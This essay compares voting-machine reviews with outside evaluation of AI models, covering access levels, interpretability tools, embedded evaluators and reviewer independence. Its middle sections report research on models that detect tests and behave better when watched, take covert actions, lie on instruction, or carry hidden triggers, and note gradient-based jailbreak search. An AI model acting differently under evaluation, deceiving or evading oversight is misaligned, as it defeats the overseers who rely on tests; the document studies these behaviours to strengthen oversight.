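A full review of a voting system requires the source code, the tools for compiling it, the vendor's technical documents, a working machine and a list of known faults. Reviewers need the tools to compile their own version. The documents explain what the vendor intended. Without them, reviewers may struggle to tell an odd but deliberate rule from a mistake. They can use the machine to test whether a weakness in the code allows a practical attack. The list of faults saves them from spending limited time finding bugs the vendor already knows about.

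When Pennsylvania examined ES&S's ExpressVote machines, examiners reviewed source code and documents, tested the whole system, tried to break into it, and analyzed its privacy and usability. The examination led to changes in how the machines handled straight-party voting, in which a voter supports all of a party's candidates with one selection.

Reviewers can sometimes manage without source code, as Halderman's team did in Georgia. In Florida, academics had the code but still couldn't explain Sarasota County's missing votes.

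### What reading code can establish

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) divides the methods for checking a program into static methods, which examine the code without running it, and dynamic methods, which run it and observe the results. Reading the code shows what data a program accepts, what kinds of output it can produce and where it treats one case differently from another. If a ballot scanner counts an oval as filled above a certain darkness, a reviewer with the code can find that threshold and test marks just above and below it, instead of guessing where to look.

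Static analysis can also prove that a program has some property whatever data it receives, for example that it never reads the wrong part of the computer's memory. Testing cannot show this for a program with more possible inputs than anyone could try. Such proofs are much easier if the programmers designed the program with them in mind.

But expert readers miss flaws in code. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected much of the internet's traffic, came from a common programming error. Anyone could read the code, yet the flaw went unnoticed for two years, and even the best commercial tools for finding that class of error failed to detect it. Deliberate faults can be even harder to spot. Kroll and colleagues mention an annual contest to write harmless-looking code that secretly does something wrong, such as miscounting votes.

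The code also doesn't fully determine what a program will do, because the program's behavior can depend on the time of day, the files on the computer or the version of some other software it uses. And no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given interesting property. Reviewers can still prove useful things about a particular program, but a review that finds no faults is weaker evidence than a proof that none exist.

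### Why nobody can read a model's behaviour off its weights

Source code reveals even less about a machine-learning model because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, it shows only how the model learns. What the model learned is in its weights, so they can seem like the AI equivalent of source code.

A model's weights are closer to an executable than to source code, and are harder to interpret than an executable. A language model turns a request into lists of numbers, multiplies them by its weights layer by layer, and produces a score for every possible next token. The weights contain no line such as "refuse if the user wants to build a weapon". Each behaviour depends on a great many weights, which also contribute to many unrelated answers. An engineer who works backwards from a ballot scanner's executable is trying to recover rules that a programmer wrote down, but nobody wrote down the rules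 in a model's weights.

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. This is a good answer to companies that cite complexity to justify disclosing nothing, since outsiders can still examine their design choices, training data and test results. But it doesn't give evaluators a way to predict a model's outputs by inspecting its billions of weights.

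Researchers do have partial tools, most of which work on activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while handling a request. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise something in those numbers, such as whether the model is processing a false statement. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and people can often tell what a feature represents. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider this one of the most promising techniques and note that researchers have applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. With steering, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether its answers change, which helps them distinguish a feature that affects behaviour from one that merely accompanies it.

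*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what such tools could add. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to suit a user's politics. Testing can find examples of this but can't rule it out. If a probe can't detect from the model's activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't using the information, though not proof, because a better probe might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has worked out how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

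### Levels of access to a model

Access to a model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and read the answers. With grey-box access, they also see some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible token. White-box access lets them examine activations and weights and alter the model. Casper and colleagues add "de facto" white-box access, in which evaluators can run any analysis on the developer's computers but can't copy the weights.

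Charnock's three levels, AL1 to AL3, also specify what information and how much time evaluators get. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; the model's written reasoning; versions saved during training; a version without safety training; the ability to switch filters on or off | System instructions; the model's available tools; intended behaviour; hazardous topics included in or left out of training; design and performance of filters; statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
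| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks tokens; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Non-public tool and data connections; settings used when the model runs; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator sets; full access to filters | Detailed contents of training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; design of the software that lets the model act as an agent; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

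Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Evaluators use it to test whether a model still has a dangerous ability after safety training has taught it to refuse. Gradients show how slight changes to the input or the weights would change the output, which makes it much faster to search for a request that gets past the model's safeguards.

Charnock suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a larger jump or when the decision to release depends on the results. Some evaluators have received less than AL1, the lowest level. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. METR once had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the company's internal results didn't contradict METR's findings.

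In January, Charnock thought AL2 was clearly within developers' reach but found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model. Developers have since begun to embed evaluators within their companies. According to Goyal and colleagues, this small group has significant access.

More time doesn't always make an evaluation more useful. A model may change considerably in the 20 business days before release, so evaluators may carefully test a version that nobody will use. Detailed documentation also can't fully replace access to the model. Charnock notes that some hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave when a particular phrase appears, are very hard to find through queries, even for someone with the whole training dataset.

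### Records outside the model

Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" access to mean access to material about how a developer built and deployed a model. Brundage and colleagues write that, for a frontier developer, this could include technical records, such as training procedures, system logs and earlier test results, as well as board minutes, approval emails, incident reports and user complaints. Auditors might also interview executives and staff, sit in on meetings or follow a safety decision from start to finish.

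Much of this has no counterpart in a voting-system review, which mainly checks whether a product counts votes correctly. An AI audit may also have to establish whether the company followed its own rules, and reviewers can't tell from the weights whether a manager overruled a safety team. The nearest election equivalent is North Carolina's list of programmers.

Records of computing power use are particularly useful because they can reveal models that the developer hasn't mentioned. If a company's chips did far more work than its declared training runs needed, auditors can ask what the rest was for. But these records are only as reliable as the system that keeps them, and Kroll and colleagues observe that an ordinary log file is easy to rewrite. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds material without a good reason.

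Brundage and colleagues also grade the confidence that an audit deserves, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. These grades are separate from Charnock's similarly named access levels. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value, while at AAL-4 they should be able to detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-4 as infeasible today.

### The case for white-box access

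Casper and colleagues argued for white-box access in 2024, when outside audits of leading closed models relied mainly on queries. They compare auditing by query alone to judging software without being able to read or modify its source code. Evaluators can try only a small fraction of the requests a model could receive, so their choice of requests shapes what they find. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault. Someone who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a separate filter blocked it.

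Gradients let evaluators search for failures more systematically. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on openly available models, then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. An evaluator with white-box access could attack the closed model directly and would probably find more failures.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. A system's answers to queries are direct evidence of how it behaves, while an auditor who only reads documents or code learns how it should behave. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access in addition to queries. But answers given during an audit are good evidence only if the system would answer the same way outside one.

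### Voting machines that can recognise a test

Before voting begins, election officials run logic and accuracy tests, in which they enter a known set of votes and check the result. These tests catch mistakes such as swapped candidates' names, but they miss other faults. ES&S's ExpressVote XL passed them in 2019 and then malfunctioned widely when Northampton County, Pennsylvania, first used it.

Deliberate tampering is even harder to catch, because malicious software can check the machine's clock, work correctly during the test and alter votes on election day. In a sworn declaration, Appel (2020) wrote that no amount of logic and accuracy testing can detect such software.

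Parallel testing is meant to remove such clues. Officials pick machines at random, set them aside on election day and vote on them as voters would in a polling place. They then compare the machines' totals with the votes they entered. The Texas Secretary of State (2007) describes a pilot in three volunteer counties on November 7, 2006, the day of Sarasota's missing votes. Each county used a different vendor's electronic voting machines. Testers took two machines from one precinct in each county and followed scripts that included changed selections, blank ballots and voting in Spanish. An observer checked every entry, and one camera recorded the screen while another filmed the room.

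The testers followed advice from Douglas Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, who warned against giving the machine any information that could reveal the test. Jones recommended choosing machines at the last possible moment, opening and closing them at the normal times, and having people rather than a device enter the votes.

Once the testers had corrected their own data-entry mistakes, all the totals matched. The report acknowledges that this is weak evidence about other machines, since the two tested in Harris County were about 0.03 percent of the county's total. It estimates that casting 50 ballots on a machine gave a somewhat better than even chance of catching software that altered 2 or 3 percent of votes in a contest, assuming the software had infected that machine and couldn't distinguish testers from voters.

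Stark and Xie (2019), in *Testing Cannot Tell Whether Ballot-Marking Devices Alter Election Outcomes*, doubt that parallel testing can ever be thorough enough. An attacker could program one of these devices, a touchscreen that prints the voter's ballot, to alter votes only around midday, for example, or only for people who use the audio interface. Even for a simple ballot with three contests and two candidates in each, they count about 6 million combinations of settings and voter behaviour, while the median American jurisdiction had only 2,980 voters in 2018.

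To concentrate on the most common combinations, testers would need to know how people really vote. Stark and Xie calculate that learning this precisely enough would require watching more than a million voters in each jurisdiction in minute detail, which would destroy ballot secrecy. They compare the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests. A single unexplained discrepancy in a parallel test would still be serious evidence of a fault, but finding none would be weaker evidence that there is no fault.

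### Models that can recognise a test

An AI model can come to recognise tests without anyone planning it. Evaluators often use invented scenarios, and a capable model may notice that a company's emails look artificial or that an opportunity to misbehave is suspiciously convenient. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass every black-box evaluation and still be dangerous in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's institute AVERI, gives test recognition as the main reason for giving evaluators more access.

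In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo found evidence that OpenAI's o3 model behaves differently when its written reasoning says it may be in a test. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. In another comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. These experiments required the ability to edit the model's reasoning as well as read it, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

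Reviewers also need more than the model's written reasoning, because a model may detect a test without writing this down. Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model with probes and with a tool that translates activations into words. The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test at a rate of 0.8 percent, while these tools found signs that it suspected a test without saying so at a rate of 6.5 percent. The higher figure depends on the tools interpreting the activations correctly, but evaluators with only the written reasoning could not have produced it.

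Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to activations, the model's written reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards, and to be able to steer the model. In Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with being tested, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo argues that a developer that uses such a method internally should let its outside evaluators use it too. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from this access, but most of its evidence comes from experiments that developers ran or helped to run.

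Steering a model this way is a bit like setting a voting machine's clock to election day. It removes one clue that a test is under way, but others may remain. Stark and Xie point out that voting software could still recognise testers by how they use the machine. Likewise, a model might have another representation of being tested that the evaluators haven't found.

Jones's advice about realism also applies to AI. Evaluators can build tests from real requests and, once a model is on sale, run some of those tests through ordinary customer accounts. They can also run far more tests than a county could on election day. But a model accepts a much wider range of inputs than a voting machine, and the public is already exposed to any danger once the model is on sale.

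Tampered voting software and a test-aware model also differ in what a reviewer could find. Someone had to write the instruction that makes a voting machine cheat on election day, so a reviewer with the complete code has a chance of spotting it. A model may have learned to recognise tests because this helped it respond well in training. In that case there is no written instruction to find, so access to the training code wouldn't help much.

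### Measuring how much access an audit needs

Giving auditors access burdens developers, so it is useful to know how much that access improves an audit. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this in three tasks. For each, they trained a small neural network to act as the auditor and varied its level of access to the model, the number of queries it could make, and its size, which stood in for computing power.

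They assumed that the researcher already knew the right answers, because the auditing network could not be trained or scored without them. The results are also only a lower bound on what is possible, since another method might do better with the same resources.

The first task was to measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers the researchers had built. Access to the models' internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditing networks. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two average outputs, and an auditor can estimate averages better with more outputs.

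In the second task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it made. It did better once it could see the model's raw score and internal layers. The developer chose the false answer to look plausible, so the auditor could detect the substitution only by examining the calculation that produced the answer.

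The third task, detecting lies, used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each model had to say whether a statement was true, and in some cases it had instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

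Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect auditor would score 1. With 3,000 example conversations but no access to the model's internal layers, the auditor averaged 0.90. With access to one layer, it averaged 0.92 using only 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing on average, so a developer could have given the auditor most of the useful information by revealing a small part of the model's activations.

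The auditor did much worse on kinds of lies it hadn't trained on, such as a model falsely denying that it knew something. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, two of the models' scores were close to chance. More training examples often made this worse, probably because the auditor had learned the peculiarities of one sort of lie.

This somewhat weakens the case for white-box access. An evaluator looking for hidden deception in a new model won't have thousands of labelled examples of it, and the study suggests that activations help much less without them. But the researchers tested only whether an auditor could recognise a lie from the activations. They didn't let the auditor fine-tune the model, edit its reasoning or steer it, and much of Apollo's evidence comes from those methods. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment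 in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

The access a reviewer needs therefore depends on the question. Someone investigating whether a model conceals its aims needs to see and alter what happens inside it. An auditor worried that a company has an undeclared model should ask for the company's computing records, because access to the declared model won't help.

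### Developers' objections and the replies

In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than accessing its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about what a model has learned. But the argument doesn't apply to activations or fine-tuning, which evaluators want because they can learn too little from source code and queries.

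Security is a more serious objection. Charnock reports that an outsider can work out parts of a model's design from token probabilities alone, and that activations and gradients might let someone recover some of the weights. A malicious evaluator could also use a version without safety training to plan a cyberattack. The main reply is that evaluators can run their analyses without the weights leaving the developer's computers, under security terms agreed beforehand. OpenAI has already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 this way.

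Keeping the weights in place doesn't remove the risk entirely, because some results reveal a lot about the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should be able to challenge a particular request and have a third party decide the dispute. They also describe letting evaluators develop their tests with complete access to a mock model, then submit those tests to run on the real one.

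Developers also worry about trade secrets, especially since an evaluator may work for several competing companies and carry ideas between them. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a bigger risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. The comparison is fair, but a developer chooses its employees and may not be able to choose its evaluators.

Outside evaluations also take up staff time and can delay a release. Charnock suggests using standard terms, so that each evaluation doesn't require a new negotiation, and having one staff member coordinate the work. These steps would help, but a month of testing before release would still be a disadvantage in a competitive market. This is a good reason to reserve the deepest access for models that are substantially more capable than their predecessors.

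Some objections may serve the company more than the public. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) warn that companies can hide self-interest behind claims that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the system. They propose a test for when a company should have to disclose more. Apollo's proposal to give outside evaluators the same kinds of access as internal ones would put a similar burden on developers. A company that used steering in its own safety tests would have to show that outsiders didn't need it or could do equally good work by other means.

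## Setting terms for reviewers: confidentiality, security and independence

A company that agrees to deep access will still want a say in who gets it. Before the review starts, the two sides have to settle who may review, who picks and pays the reviewers, where they work and what they may copy. They also have to agree on which other jobs the reviewers must turn down and who decides disputes. These terms can matter as much as the access, because a developer that picks friendly evaluators, or can dismiss awkward ones, has less to fear from giving them full access.

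### How voting reviews settled the terms

In most state reviews, the vendor doesn't choose who reads its code. In 2007, California Secretary of State Debra Bowen hired the University of California to re-examine the state's voting machines, and two of the university's computer scientists, Matt Bishop and David Wagner, put the teams together. Illinois requires qualified reviewers with no ties to any vendor, and North Carolina lets party chairs send experts as long as none is a competitor.

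Vendors have tried to choose the reviewers themselves. After the odd totals in New Jersey's 2008 primary, officials in Union County planned to send machines to Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. Sequoia threatened legal action to protect its intellectual property and offered reviews by firms it had picked. The county then dropped the plan. Felten's colleague Appel got two of the county's machines that summer only because a judge ordered it.

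Vendors sometimes have grounds to doubt a reviewer's independence. In 2003, Aviel Rubin of Johns Hopkins University and three colleagues published a damaging analysis of Diebold code that the company had left on an unprotected server. Rubin then acknowledged that he sat on the advisory board of VoteHere, which sold rival voting technology, and held its stock options. He resigned and gave up the options. Later reviews for the state of Maryland confirmed many of the flaws, but the conflict of interest had given Diebold an easy reply to the criticism.

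Who hires the reviewers seems to matter more than who pays them. In California, vendors pay for the examination of their systems, but the state hires the examiners. In federal testing, manufacturers both choose and pay the laboratories. In 2006, the EAC refused interim accreditation to Ciber, which had tested much of the country's voting software, because the company couldn't show that it was carrying out all the required tests. The manufacturers paying Ciber had little reason to complain if it skipped tests.

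Reviewers could still copy code after signing a confidentiality agreement, so the parties usually control the room and the computers too. The teams that attacked the machines in California's 2007 review worked in a secured room at the Secretary of State's offices. Judges imposed similar controls on Appel's team and on Halderman's, including cameras in Halderman's case. But a vendor that can see reviewers' screens learns which weakness they are pursuing. Court orders in patent suits often deal with this by letting the owner's staff watch the reviewers but not read their notes. Many orders also bar an expert who has seen the code from helping to write patent applications in the same field for a year or two.

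### The leaks in Georgia and Colorado

On January 7, 2021, the elections supervisor of Coffee County, Georgia, let employees of SullivanStrickler, an Atlanta data-forensics firm, into the county's elections office. Allies of Donald Trump had hired the firm to look for evidence of fraud in the presidential election. Its staff copied the county's election server, memory cards and other equipment and put the files on a file-sharing site, from which people in several states downloaded them. In September 2022, twenty months later, Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger announced that Georgia would replace the county's equipment.

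Prosecutors in Fulton County included the copying in their 2023 racketeering case against Trump and 18 others. Two of the people charged over it, the lawyer Sidney Powell and the bail bondsman Scott Hall, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. In November 2025, a new prosecutor dropped the case against the remaining defendants.

Officials in Colorado found out much sooner. In May 2021, Tina Peters, the clerk of Mesa County, used another person's identity to get an outsider into the room where state staff were updating the county's Dominion software. Copies of the server's hard drive, made before and after the update, were circulating by August, along with passwords for the machines. Secretary of State Jena Griswold barred the county from using the equipment, which it had to replace. A jury convicted Peters in August 2024, and a judge sentenced her to nine years in prison. By then, the legislature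 had forbidden anyone to copy a voting system's hard drive without the state's permission and had required key cards and video surveillance wherever counties keep the equipment.

In both leaks, people whose jobs gave them access let others in. Authorised reviewers caused neither, and nobody has reported a comparable leak from the supervised reviews in New Jersey, Georgia or California. Custodians can also leak by accident. In October 2024, Griswold's department admitted that it had published hundreds of partial voting-machine passwords in a hidden tab of a spreadsheet on its website. An AI developer that worries about outside evaluators should therefore worry at least as much about its own staff, although bringing in evaluators does increase the number of people who could make the same mistakes.

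### METR inside Anthropic

Until this autumn, most outside evaluators tested models remotely under non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from the company's contracts, which made both the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement confidential. ES&S had put similar secrecy clauses in some of its county contracts. An evaluator under such a clause might be unable to tell readers how the company had limited the evaluation.

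The Hugging Face attack strengthened the argument for putting evaluators inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model shortly before release couldn't have caught that incident because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an evaluator can't check from the finished model alone, such as whether monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

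In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can see roughly what its internal risk assessors see. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

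Company laptops make it easier to keep confidential files from leaving the building and to cut off a lost device's access. But a company can usually see what people do on its machines, so Anthropic could in principle learn which line of inquiry METR was following. Evaluators need an assurance that only the security team will look at records of their activity, and only when it suspects a breach. They also need somewhere to keep notes that the company can't erase, given what happened to the newspaper publishers' search results on OpenAI's virtual machine.

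METR's team became productive quickly and had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* by November 5, although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledges in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

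### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower. Each of the four organisations has its own subject:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
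- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts), setting its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting models' internals, will help to monitor and debug training.

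If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend 24 person-months, about eight times what Halderman's team spent on Georgia's machines. OpenAI is therefore offering substantial time, and the restrictions are mostly on what the evaluators can look at and whom they can talk to.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. The team can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited reasoning. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to an employee's access. It can take a disagreement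 to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or approach the committee directly.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews essential because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

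The rule on conversations has much the same effect as having a company observer in the room. An employee with a safety complaint is unlikely to raise it if the evaluator must first tell the employer. A better rule would let evaluators hear anyone in confidence and involve the company only to confirm facts.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A company that might sell itself to the developer it assesses has an obvious conflict of interest, even if it has refused once.

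METR now works with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time, which raises the question of whether one person should be allowed to work inside both. Barring individuals from doing so would limit the risk of someone carrying ideas between competitors, but extending the bar to whole organisations would be much more damaging. Few organisations have the necessary skills, and an evaluator that has seen two companies' safeguards can tell when one company's are unusually weak. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually delay a person's move between an inspector and the company inspected.

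### How METR protects what it learns

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs, and they work in a separate, secret copy of METR's code. Staff log in with physical security keys, and most services accept only approved devices.

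Much of the policy concerns ordinary slips. A meeting title can appear on the screen outside a conference room, and someone who denies having access to one model may reveal by elimination which model they do have. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR logs slips and near-misses. It also tells staff not to base comments about developers on non-public information. This protects the developers' secrets, but it also restricts what the people who know a company best can say about it outside an official report.

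These measures didn't prevent two incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key that METR's software used to query public models. They used it for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, which the developer had supplied free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* explains that nobody noticed sooner because METR's large evaluations often produce strange errors, and a few more didn't stand out. METR wasn't paying for the credits, so it had no natural limit on spending, and at the time it couldn't set limits on individual keys.

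In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR had received a tip that the attackers wanted money and might be looking for access to frontier models. METR (2026) believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near-misses and increased its spending on security. In the other incident, the thieves got only what paying customers could already use, but a key to an unreleased model without safety training would have been far more dangerous.

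### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to work out which safeguards suit which kinds of access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, published their framework in May after three workshops.

Its Access–Risk Matrix gives a rough severity rating to each of seven risks for each of six types of access. The types of access range from sending queries to examining a model's internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. Four of the risks are that someone might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities, tamper with it or get round its safety measures. The other three are that an evaluator might expose material by accident, have a password or key stolen, or still have access after the job ends. Hurel and colleagues then match the risks with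 technical, procedural or contractual safeguards and assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both.

METR's stolen key shows how this could help. The key allowed only queries, and the risk was that someone would steal it. Either the developer or METR could have limited the loss by setting a spending cap and an expiry date, without restricting what METR's researchers could study.

The severity ratings come from expert judgement rather than records of how often such breaches happen. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops, so evaluators may want to dispute some of the ratings. The framework does not cover access by government regulators.

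### Who can dismiss the evaluator

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test better than most. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for this work, and IT之家 reports that its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. But METR accepts free access and computing credits from developers. The March theft gives some idea of their value, and an evaluator that lost them might have to abandon its largest tests.

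Accenture is further from the ideal. Anthropic pays it, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but it also sells services that help companies use Claude, and a harsh report could hurt those sales.

Personal ties are harder to avoid. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined the board after the investigation finished. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR. AI companies reply that the research community is small and that their former employees are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true, but some White House officials still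 consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic's staff to restrain the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged the social ties. The point about revocation seems the most serious, because even an evaluator with no conflicts would have to leave if the company withdrew its invitation. Ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic, especially after a critical report, which gives METR some protection, but much less than a legal right to stay would.

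Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside large American banks. But examiners work for a government agency that is legally entitled to examine the bank's affairs, and the bank can neither choose nor remove them. Banks pay for examinations through fees to agencies such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but an examiner's salary doesn't depend on pleasing any one bank. Senior examiners must also wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. California has a similar arrangement, where the vendor pays and the state hires.

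Even that much independence doesn't guarantee good supervision. About 110 federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, but none were stationed in the investment office whose trades lost the bank more than $6 billion. Six evaluators at Anthropic could easily miss something too, and OpenAI's evaluators can examine only what their agreements allow.

Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The most useful change would be for a public body to appoint the evaluators and collect their funding from developers. The evaluators could still work in the developers' offices, with the same laptops.

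### The developers' case for vetting

Developers would still have good reasons to check whoever the public body sent. An evaluator may handle unreleased models with few safeguards, and a foreign intelligence service would want to place someone in that job. An evaluator could also profit by trading on what they learned, since IT之家 reported that Anthropic was planning a share offering at a valuation above $2 trillion when METR's staff moved in. METR already warns staff in its policy against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects where they may have inside knowledge.

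Coffee County also shows what can happen when people with a strong interest in one answer get unsupervised access. Compared with that risk, a background check, a declaration of investments and a ban on removing files are modest requirements. But OpenAI itself decides whether to approve Transluce's staff, which is a problem because it could reject a persistent critic and cite confidentiality as the reason.

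Courts have a workable procedure for deciding which experts may see secret code. The party that wants the review typically names its expert in advance, the code's owner has a few days to object, and the judge decides whether the objection is good enough. A regulator could do the same for AI evaluators, with a short list of valid grounds for objection, such as a security risk, a financial interest or current work for a competitor. Public criticism of the company should not be a valid ground.

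## Carrying out the review and reading its findings

Once reviewers have access, they must divide the work, finish before officials need an answer, and explain how much their findings prove. California's 2007 review of its voting machines is a useful example because most of its paperwork, from the draft criteria to the final orders, is public.

### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

Debra Bowen's office released draft criteria for the review that March and took comments from counties, vendors and campaign groups. According to the California Secretary of State, the final criteria went into the contract with the University of California. The researchers examined one system each from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, including the polling-place machines and the county computers that prepared ballots and added up votes.

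David Wagner supervised the teams that read source code and documents. Matt Bishop supervised the accessibility tests and the "red teams", which tried to break into the equipment. The document reviewers, two or three people for each system, read earlier laboratory reports, the state's test data and the instructions for running an election. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* lists four to eight people on each code team, including Dan Wallach and J. Alex Halderman, the expert witnesses in the Florida and Georgia lawsuits.

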